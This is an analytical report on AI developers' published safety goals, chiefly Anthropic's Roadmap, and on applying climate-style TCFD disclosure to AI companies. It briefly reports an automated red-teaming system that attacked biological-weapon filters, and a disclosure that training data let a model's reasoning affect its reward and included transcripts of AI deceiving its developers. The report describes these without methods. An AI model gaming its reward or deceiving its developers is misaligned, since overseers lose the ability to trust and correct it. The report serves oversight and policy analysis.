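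On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. By then it had finished its first security projects and the work on testing safeguards, and had retired the alignment goal. It had about seven weeks left to meet its logging goal. Anthropic based its finding on future models, so the logging could still be ready before those models are.

### The Roadmap's record from April to October 2026

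Anthropic set eight goals in February and added two security projects in April. The table covers those it had closed by 19 October, based on the update log and Anthropic's archive of closed goals, *Previous goals*.

| Goal | Original deadline | Outcome | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met | It began two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March | It set no follow-up goal because other internal processes would keep the work moving |
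| Study how the company could work under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | It moved resources to wider security improvements |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | Met | The prototype runs on live systems |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Met, then replaced by two new goals | It counted its Advanced AI Framework |
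| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | It is reconsidering which alignment goals work best |
| Outperform outsiders at finding holes in its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 | Its system matched or beat the best human attempt in every comparison |

By its own account, Anthropic met four of the eight February goals and retired one. The other three were not yet due.

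The policy goal, which called for "ambitious" proposals, is the easiest to verify. Anthropic recorded it as met on 8 July, a week after the deadline, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had covered the policy framework on 10 June, so the proposals were published on time. The framework recommends, among other things, that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Readers may disagree about whether the proposals were ambitious.

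### The red-teaming goal

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters, and it wanted an in-house red-teaming method at least as effective as all their work combined. In February it had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared its results with those of people who had attacked the filters between April and September. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of filters, the system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human attempts had taken weeks or months.

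This is the most specific result in the log, since it has a baseline, a deadline and a count. But Anthropic built the system, ran the human competition and judged the winner. It also deferred a fuller account to a later blog post. The goal covered filters for chemical weapons too, which Anthropic did not mention in the result.

This kind of success shows that Anthropic has become better at finding weaknesses, but not how many remain. To show that, Anthropic would have needed a different target, such as doubling the time an expert takes to get past the filters.

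### The postponed security project

One of the two projects Anthropic began in April was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. In the first phase, Anthropic would list the components it needed and make a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed this phase by four and a half months. It argued that other security work would do more for safety in the meantime, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. For a time the Roadmap wrongly gave the new deadline as 15 September. Anthropic corrected the date in July and recorded the correction in the log, so readers could tell the changed date was not a second postponement.

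In October, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had listed the necessary controls and built prototype environments, but had not concentrated on physical security. The update contains no figures for costs or timelines. The archive still marks the goal as completed, though a stricter grader might have called it partly met. The work seems to have made Anthropic more optimistic about isolation, since it now plans to run models in isolated environments soon.

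The other project was a method for checking whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such a check could reveal that an attacker had secretly altered the model. Anthropic built the prototype by the deadline. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

### The retired alignment goal

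Claude's Constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants Claude to have. The alignment goal had several parts, and Anthropic reported different results for them:

| Part of the goal | Result reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done |
| Assess models against it, partly by studying their internal workings | Done |
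| Try to break the company's own arguments that its models are aligned | Done less extensively than intended |
| Check a sample of training data against the Constitution | Done at first, then stopped as a routine |

Anthropic stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. This result would justify stopping them if the data were clean, but it could also mean the checks were too weak to detect problems. In August, Anthropic had disclosed that some training examples accidentally let a model's written reasoning affect its reward, and that it had again trained models on transcripts of AI deceiving its developers. Anthropic did not explain in its October update whether the data checks could have caught either problem.

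An earlier change had loosened one part of the goal. Anthropic first planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the internal version. In July it moved the start of the 90 days to the deployment of a model trained on the new version. If Anthropic changed the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would move from 30 May to 30 August. Anthropic called this a clarification. The change may be reasonable, since a draft that no deployed model has been trained on affects few people, but it means the public sees the new rules later.

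The 90-day promise is still in place, but it is a procedural deadline and belongs under governance. The Roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since 19 October. Therefore, when Amodei announced the training delay six weeks later, readers had no current alignment target to help them judge the higher standard that the delay was meant to achieve.

The Roadmap also still lists consistent alignment audits and other ways of upholding the Constitution among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place when AI can automate research. The retired goal therefore remains as an expectation without its own deadline.

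### The goals still open

Anthropic listed five open goals on 19 October. The table applies the TCFD's tests to the short description of each goal. Anthropic also writes more detailed versions, which can contain more specific indicators, as the one for the red-teaming goal did.

| Goal | Deadline | Starting point | Indicator | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Not needed | A published proposal on funding, access and independence | Yes |
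| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Not stated | Effective investigations with "minimal or no human involvement" | Only with Anthropic's data |
| Moving towards "eyes on everything" in AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not stated | Central records of all critical work, which AI searches for threats | Only with inside access |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Not needed | A published proposal, or an explanation of why there is none | Yes |
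| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | A list of improvements | A "strong majority" of the list | Only with inside access |

All five goals have deadlines. The two policy goals are the easiest to check because each ends in a publication, but Anthropic could meet both without making any model safer. It could meet the January goal by explaining why it had no proposal.

The goals with the most direct effect on safety are harder to judge. If the list of security improvements had 50 items, one reader might accept 30 as a strong majority, while another might expect 45. In October, Anthropic also added security for data centres and computing platforms, which makes the goal more ambitious but changes the total against which readers measure progress. A company with a climate target faces the same problem when it buys another business, and it usually recalculates its base-year emissions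 to include the acquisition.

The goal on attack investigations would pass all three tests if Anthropic wrote it like this, with invented figures:

> In October 2026, our system completed 20% of cyberattack investigations without human help, and outside experts agreed with 70% of its conclusions. By 1 January 2027, we aim to raise these figures to 60% and 90%.

The second percentage matters because a system could easily finish more investigations by doing them badly.

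### The goal due on 15 December

Anthropic appears not to have met this goal by 6 December, nine days before the deadline. The live Roadmap still listed it as open in late November, and the company does not seem to have published a separate proposal since.

It has published something close. On 30 November, Amodei offered an "early outline" of legislation that would require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with about the same access as an employee. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes the proposed requirement and supports it on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The Roadmap calls for more detail than a principle, including how governments could support these evaluators, who would pay them and what would protect their independence.

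The same essay is relevant to the goal due in January. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland projects that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and would like a longer wait. Anthropic could count the essay towards either goal, as it counted the June framework towards the earlier one.

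Anthropic has some experience to draw on for the December proposal. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no settled system of funding. Because Anthropic expects to invest so much of its own money, it will need to explain how evaluators can remain independent of the developers they assess.

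### Who grades the results

Anthropic writes the goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what evidence to publish. As one check, its Responsible Scaling Policy requires each Risk Report, which Anthropic also writes, to cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. The next report is due by mid-February 2027 and should therefore discuss the alignment goal.

Anthropic chooses what to include in the Roadmap and what to leave out. Amodei recognised the same problem with the company's model cards and risk reports in a September essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

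Embedded evaluators could help. Anthropic says they will be able to verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR could, for example, check whether the central records cover all critical work. But this access would not settle what counts as a strong majority, so Anthropic would still have to define its goals more precisely.

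### The case for and against revisable goals

The best argument for letting a company revise its safety goals is that they can become outdated much faster than climate targets. A tonne of carbon dioxide will have much the same effect in 2030 as it does today, but a security project chosen in February may be a poor use of staff by May. A company that had to finish the project anyway might look reliable but leave its models less safe than they could have been.

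Revisable goals can also be more ambitious. Anthropic wants the Roadmap to act as a "forcing function" for work that needs several departments and may conflict with commercial priorities. If every missed goal counted as a broken promise, the company would have a reason to choose easy ones. California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, which could strengthen that incentive. Mowshowitz wondered whether such laws were why Anthropic avoided calling the Roadmap's goals "commitments".

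In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects mainly that flexibility leaves the public with little except trust, and writes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". Anthropic's earlier policy was valuable to outsiders because it required the company to do what it had promised even if that became expensive, or admit that it had not. Mowshowitz does not object in principle to aspirational goals alongside firm commitments, but finds no firm commitments in the new policy.

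Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Outsiders can't easily enforce this, because it depends on the company's motives. A company about to miss its deadline could publish the same explanation as one that has found something better to do.

The record so far gives each side some support. Anthropic postponed the security project openly and delivered most of it by the new date, and readers can use the archive to judge the changes. Anthropic's handling of the alignment goal is harder to defend, because it retired the goal 18 days after the deadline with one part less complete than planned. It could have first graded the goal as partly met and then explained why it would not renew it.

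### Dated goals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to have no equivalent of the Roadmap. The deadlines in their current frameworks are for reviews and updates, which fall under governance.

OpenAI once set a dated safety target. In July 2023 it gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The promise of computing power had a clear indicator, although outsiders would have needed OpenAI's internal figures to check it. OpenAI did not define what would count as solving the problems. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024 and appears never to have published a progress report against the target.

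OpenAI's better-known target dates are for capabilities rather than safety. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of building an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching these goals early could increase the risk by leaving less time to prepare safeguards. The dates would be more useful to a reader concerned with safety if OpenAI also gave dates for the protections such systems would need.

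Google DeepMind set a smaller target in May 2024, when it published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. In February 2025 it reported that it had built the framework into its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Google does not seem to have set another target with a deadline since then.

### Coverage grades for targets

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
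|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics and targets (c): Which targets has the company set for severe risks, and how is it performing against them? | Partial | Empty | Empty |

Anthropic is well ahead of the others because it publishes deadlines, outcomes and reasons. It does not get a full grade because some of its goals are too general to check and it has no dated target for alignment. OpenAI gets no credit for its old alignment target because it disbanded the team working on it and its current documents do not report on the target. Google could earn a partial grade by adding a date to any of the safeguards it already plans.

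## What a four-part report would add and where it would fall short

A developer could answer all eleven TCFD items in one annual document, with short summaries and pointers to what it already publishes. Anthropic is a good test case because it publishes more under these headings than OpenAI or Google, which would probably have to add more.

### A four-part report for Anthropic

The table sketches a report on 2026 that Anthropic might publish in early 2027.

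| Item | Can existing documents fill it? | What Anthropic would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (a): board oversight | Partly, from the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Trust's commentary | Dates of board and Trust meetings on safety, and anything they sent back |
| Governance (b): management's role | Yes, from the Responsible Scaling Policy | Nothing |
| Strategy (a): risks and opportunities over time | Partly, from the Roadmap, the Risk Report and the S-1 | The main risks and opportunities it expects within one, three and ten years |
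| Strategy (b): effect on the business | Partly, from the S-1 | Revenue by level of protection, the cost of safeguards and sales lost to delays |
| Strategy (c): resilience | Partly, from Appendix A of the policy | A test of its finances against a long delay, a careless rival and strict legal limits |
| Risk management (a): finding and assessing risks | Yes, from the Risk Report and system cards | Nothing |
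| Risk management (b): reducing risks | Yes, from the Risk Report and system cards | Nothing |
| Risk management (c): link to overall risk management | No | How catastrophic risks rank beside ordinary ones, and who moves staff between them |
| Metrics and targets (a): measures | Yes, from the Risk Report and system cards | Nothing, though the previous year's figures would help |
| Metrics and targets (b): harm or residual risk | Partly, from the Risk Report | A range for residual risk, split between its own use and use by others |
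| Metrics and targets (c): targets and progress | Partly, from the Roadmap | Starting points for its goals, and a dated goal for alignment |

Four of the eleven entries need nothing new. Anthropic must already hold many of the facts missing from the other seven, such as when its board met and how much each model earned. The resilience test and the split of residual risk would take more work, because the company would have to do the analysis before publishing it.

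Risk management (c) is the only item with no existing text to build on. An entry could be quite short, as in this invented example:

> Our risk committee ranks 40 risks on one scale. In 2026 it ranked help with biological weapons first, theft of a model second and a leak of customer data sixth. As a result, we moved 30 engineers from fraud prevention to the biology filters.

### Decisions that the new information would inform

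| New information | Investor | Regulator | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the board sent back | How to vote on the directors that shareholders elect | Whether to question the board after an incident | Whether to believe a promise of oversight |
| Revenue by level of protection | How much to pay for the shares | Which company has the most to lose from a strict rule and may need closer inspection | How sceptically to treat the company's lobbying on that rule |
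| Resilience test | Whether the company has enough cash | How long a compulsory pause the company could survive | Whether to support a pause |
| Ranking of risks | Whether managers are working on the largest possible losses | Where to start an inspection | Whether the company treats catastrophe as seriously as it claims |
| Split of residual risk | Which kinds of liability could grow | Whether to regulate internal use as well as releases | Whether rules for public products are enough |
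| Dated alignment goal | Whether the next model is likely to be late | When to check progress | Whether the company did what it planned |

Revenue by level of protection would show how much money a halt in sales puts at risk. Anthropic earned about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. If models under its strictest protections brought in half of that, a three-month halt to their sale would put about $8.4 billion at risk (3 × $2.8 billion). If they brought in a tenth, the figure would be about $1.7 billion. An investor would value the company differently in the two cases, and a regulator would expect much stronger resistance to a halt in the first case.

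Few members of the public would read such a report. The public would benefit mainly through journalists and campaign groups, who now have to gather the same information from a safety framework, several system cards and a share prospectus.

### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its central requirement is that large developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they define and assess thresholds (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). They must also update the framework every year and report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that they wanted more transparency but that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care (AGORA,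 *California SB 53*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says both laws now define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

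The New York act requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services. An office in that department will administer the act, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A financial regulator would be well placed to judge a resilience test, but the statement that large developers must file with it appears to include only one financial detail, which is who owns those that are privately held.

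The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs gives regulators a full safety framework and a report on each model, while the public may see only summaries. The code also calls for estimates of when a company's models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its public summary, contains no such estimates.

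| Item | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (a) | In part | In part | Yes |
| Governance (b) | In part | In part | Yes |
| Strategy (a) | In part | In part | In part |
| Strategy (b) | No | No | No |
| Strategy (c) | No | No | No |
| Risk management (a) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management (b) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management (c) | No | No | No |
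| Metrics and targets (a) | In part | In part | Yes |
| Metrics and targets (b) | In part | In part | In part |
| Metrics and targets (c) | No | No | No |

"Yes" means the company must give the information to someone, possibly a regulator. California and New York get "in part" for governance because a developer can describe its internal practices without explaining what its board does. All three get "in part" for Strategy (a) because they cover risks but not commercial opportunities.

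None of the three covers resilience, targets, the effect on the business, or the link to overall risk management. These four items make up much of the new material in the Anthropic table.

OpenAI comes close to a resilience statement when it records its reasons for accepting a model's risk, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This tests the safety argument against different futures, and a resilience statement would test the business in the same way. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm from several dangers, but its public framework does not include the estimates.

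### How many companies made each climate disclosure

Climate reporting gives some idea of which parts of a voluntary AI report companies would complete. For its *2023 Status Report*, the TCFD used AI to search the reports of 1,365 large companies for each disclosure. The percentages are for the 2022 financial year.

| Item | All companies | Technology and media companies | Rise since 2020, all companies (points) |
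|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (a): board oversight | 64% | 43% | 25 |
| Governance (b): management's role | 44% | 32% | 21 |
| Strategy (a): risks and opportunities | 62% | 38% | 26 |
| Strategy (b): effect on the business | 43% | 27% | 17 |
| Strategy (c): resilience | 11% | 5% | 7 |
| Risk management (a): finding and assessing risks | 36% | 14% | 22 |
| Risk management (b): managing risks | 39% | 20% | 20 |
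| Risk management (c): link to overall risk management | 25% | 7% | 14 |
| Metrics and targets (a): measures | 71% | 67% | 13 |
| Metrics and targets (b): emissions | 66% | 65% | 16 |
| Metrics and targets (c): targets | 66% | 56% | 24 |

The average company made 5.3 of the eleven disclosures, up from 3.2 two years earlier. Technology and media companies averaged 3.7, the fewest of the eight industries. The TCFD suggests this may be because climate change threatens them less directly.

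AI developers' reports are strongest on finding and reducing risks, which most climate reporters left out, and weak on targets, which two-thirds of climate reporters disclosed. Targets are harder for AI developers to set without a unit like the tonne of emissions.

Resilience is a weak point in both fields. The TCFD's *2018 Status Report* (2018) found that few companies described their resilience or disclosed the financial impact of climate change. In a later survey of more than 200 companies, nearly 90% called the resilience item somewhat or very difficult, according to the FSB's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023). JD Supra's *IFRS Foundation Reports Progress on Corporate Climate-Related Disclosures* reports that resilience was still the least reported item for 2023, when only 2–3% of a larger sample made all eleven disclosures.

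The ranking of the other items depends on how researchers count. CDP's *Scaling the Standard 2026* (2026) covers 10,413 companies that filled in a questionnaire from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. Some 88% answered every question on governance and 83% every question on risk management, but only 31% answered every question on metrics. In the TCFD's review, a company could get credit for disclosing some of its metrics, whereas CDP's 31% includes only companies that answered all the metrics questions.

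### Cheap talk and cherry-picking

The best-known criticism of voluntary climate reporting comes from Bingler, Kraus and Leippold. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find sentences about climate risk in company reports and sort them into the four TCFD categories, partly using more than 17,000 sentences labelled by people. They ran the model on six years of annual reports, including some from before 2017, from over 800 companies that publicly supported the TCFD.

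Disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between the TCFD's launch and 2020. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, where a company can describe committees and procedures. Disclosure on strategy and metrics, which investors need to judge a company's exposure, stayed particularly low outside energy and utilities. Bingler and colleagues suspect that many supporters had rearranged information they already published. The peer-reviewed version, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler et al., 2022), concludes that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk and that companies chose to report mainly information of little financial importance.

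That study looked only at supporters, so it couldn't show what they would have disclosed without the TCFD. Hejrani's *Climate Reporting Based on Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) Framework* compared supporters with other US companies between 2011 and 2023, using related models. After 2017, supporters increased their disclosure more than the others did on governance, strategy and risk management, but not on metrics.

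Strategy was the largest category in Hejrani's sample, partly because the category is broad. A company can write pages about future storms under strategy without estimating what they would cost. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the TCFD changed much, but neither gives a reason to expect financial figures from a voluntary report.

Legal requirements seem to help. Bingler and colleagues found much more disclosure, especially on strategy and metrics, in France, where a law had required large financial institutions to report on climate in detail since 2016.

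New Zealand went further and required climate reports from about 200 large companies, banks, insurers and fund managers. *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose* (Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues, 2025) found that both the number of reports and their compliance with the national standard jumped when the rule took effect. The law allowed some exemptions in the first year, and companies most often used the ones for financial impacts and for comparisons with earlier years.

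Under an AI rule modelled on New Zealand's, companies would therefore probably describe their governance well from the start but take longer to report the cost of a delayed model. Lawmakers could plan for this by letting companies give ranges in the first year and setting a date for precise figures.

### Evidence that investors respond

Hejrani also looked at share prices over the three days around each annual report. An abnormal return is the part of a price change that the wider market doesn't explain. If a share rises by 3% when a 1% rise would be expected from its usual pattern, the abnormal return is 2%. Supporters that disclosed more than expected, particularly on governance and strategy, tended to have higher abnormal returns after 2017, but other companies did not.

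Hejrani also cites contrary evidence from Demers and colleagues (2024), who studied what companies told CDP and got mixed results. The results suggested that investors may not have believed the companies' own estimates of financial impact.

In New Zealand, Gehricke and colleagues compared fund managers who had to report with those who did not. After the reporting rule took effect, the managers it covered moved towards companies with lower emissions for their size and improved their funds' sustainability ratings relative to the others.

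A Canadian study found a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. *From U.S. Dependence to Global Capital* (Sood, 2026) followed 206 companies through the tariff shock of April 2025. Holdings by institutions outside North America grew by 24.6% more at companies that followed the TCFD than at comparable companies that did not. Nearly all the difference came from European investors. The result was significant only at the 10% level, and Sood calls it suggestive.

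Investors may react before any new reports appear. *Stock Market Reaction to Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Announcements* (Florackis, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and colleagues, 2025) found that the announcement of a rule alone led institutional investors to take carbon into account. According to an evidence review from Queen's University's Smith School of Business, the early costs of compulsory reporting fall mainly on companies with weaker environmental and social performance. Those companies have the least reason to report voluntarily, and the same would probably be true of careless AI developers.

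None of this shows that disclosure reduced harm. A fund manager can lower a fund's emissions by selling shares in a coal company, even if the company burns as much coal as before. Gehricke and colleagues write that it is too early to tell whether New Zealand's rule has cut emissions.

Investors also have less choice in AI. A fund manager who sells shares in one bank or food company can choose from dozens of others, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and some of them do not sell shares to the public.

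### Are investors the right readers?

One objection is that investors are the wrong audience for catastrophic risk because they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. An accident that caused either $200 billion or $2 trillion of damage could wipe out its shareholders. Since they would lose the same amount in both cases, they have no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that would reduce the damage from $2 trillion to $200 billion.

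This is a good reason not to rely on investors alone. Some large investors do have broader interests. For example, a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on almost all of them after a severe pandemic. Investors are also suited to judging whether a company can afford a delay. But regulators and voters should decide how much catastrophic risk to allow, so the report would need to include the information on harm to others that a strictly financial TCFD report could leave out.

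### Can an annual report keep up?

The Astra episode took 27 days from OpenAI's first announcement to the start of the release. An annual report might cover it seven months later, after a newer model had replaced Astra, and that would be too late to help anyone who needed to respond to the danger.

The annual report should cover things that change slowly or make sense only over a longer period, such as board decisions, finances and progress towards targets. System cards and incident reports would still cover new models and emergencies. Listed US companies already combine both kinds of reporting, since they file annual reports and must also disclose certain major events within four business days.

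One advantage of a fixed annual reporting date is that the report could include a model the company abandoned as too dangerous to launch.

### Lawsuits, secrecy and empty wording

Companies may respond to legal risk by saying less. Gehricke and colleagues cite research suggesting that when investors or campaigners sue one company over its disclosures, its peers make theirs harder to verify and less informative about the future. According to Sood, many large oil and gas producers in Canada withdrew their sustainability disclosures after the country passed a law against misleading environmental claims in June 2024. Hejrani notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission complained in 2024 of climate disclosures that were "frequently boilerplate".

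Vague promises also became more common while support for the TCFD grew. In a follow-up study of 14,584 annual reports, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues measured "cheap talk" as the share of climate commitments without specific, checkable content. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of commitments rose by nearly 20%, while cheap talk rose by almost 80%. It was more common among companies that supported the TCFD and less common among those that investors had singled out for direct pressure through the Climate Action 100+ initiative.

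As a remedy, the follow-up study suggests that investors question individual developers about missing answers. Developers could also concentrate on reporting facts about the past. A company takes little legal risk by truthfully reporting that its board met six times and sent back one Risk Report. Forecasts are riskier. US law gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with proper warnings, but this protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic therefore has more reason for caution now than it would have after listing.

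Secrecy is harder to solve. A company could give regulators the exact details and publish only ranges, but the public would then have to trust regulators to read the details properly.

### A completed table can look like safety

A developer could fill all eleven rows and still be dangerous. The TCFD didn't assess the quality of companies' disclosures in its review, so the 4% of companies that made all eleven may include some that made them poorly. The amount of text is no better a guide. Research cited in *Detecting Greenwashing* found that companies with higher emissions tend to disclose more about climate, and that vague commitments are correlated with bad press.

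In AI, a reader might similarly take Anthropic's long Risk Report as evidence that Anthropic is the safest developer, when a long report could also mean that the company has more problems to explain. A total such as "nine out of eleven" would make this mistake easier to make, because it would give a page about committees as much weight as an estimate of residual risk.

Readers could mistake a complete report for a clean record, but two design choices would reduce the problem. The report could open with the largest remaining risks and the year's failures. A reader who sees "our biology filters were off for 11 months" on the first page is unlikely to make that mistake. An outside reviewer could also check the answers for accuracy and publish any disagreement. Neither choice would prevent misreading altogether.

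### The needs of safety researchers

Safety researchers may see a four-part report as a waste of scarce expertise. They want test methods, transcripts and results for particular models, which system cards provide in much more detail than an annual summary could. The staff who would write the summary may be the same people who run the tests. In a survey by Gehricke and colleagues, the New Zealand companies' main complaints included shortages of staff and money, unreliable data and having to follow several reporting frameworks at once. AI developers already face reporting rules in California and the EU, and will soon face them in New York.

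The report should link to system cards instead of repeating them. In Anthropic's case, most of the new material would come from its finance department and the board's secretary, so its safety researchers could spend most of their time on other work. The first report would probably be the most expensive. In the New Zealand survey, companies that had reported voluntarily before the law took effect mentioned every kind of difficulty less often than companies that had not.

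A four-part report would also help safety researchers work out why safeguards fail. A system card can show that a safeguard failed a test, but not that the company had cut the safeguard's budget or that the board had asked for a delay, and researchers would need both kinds of information.
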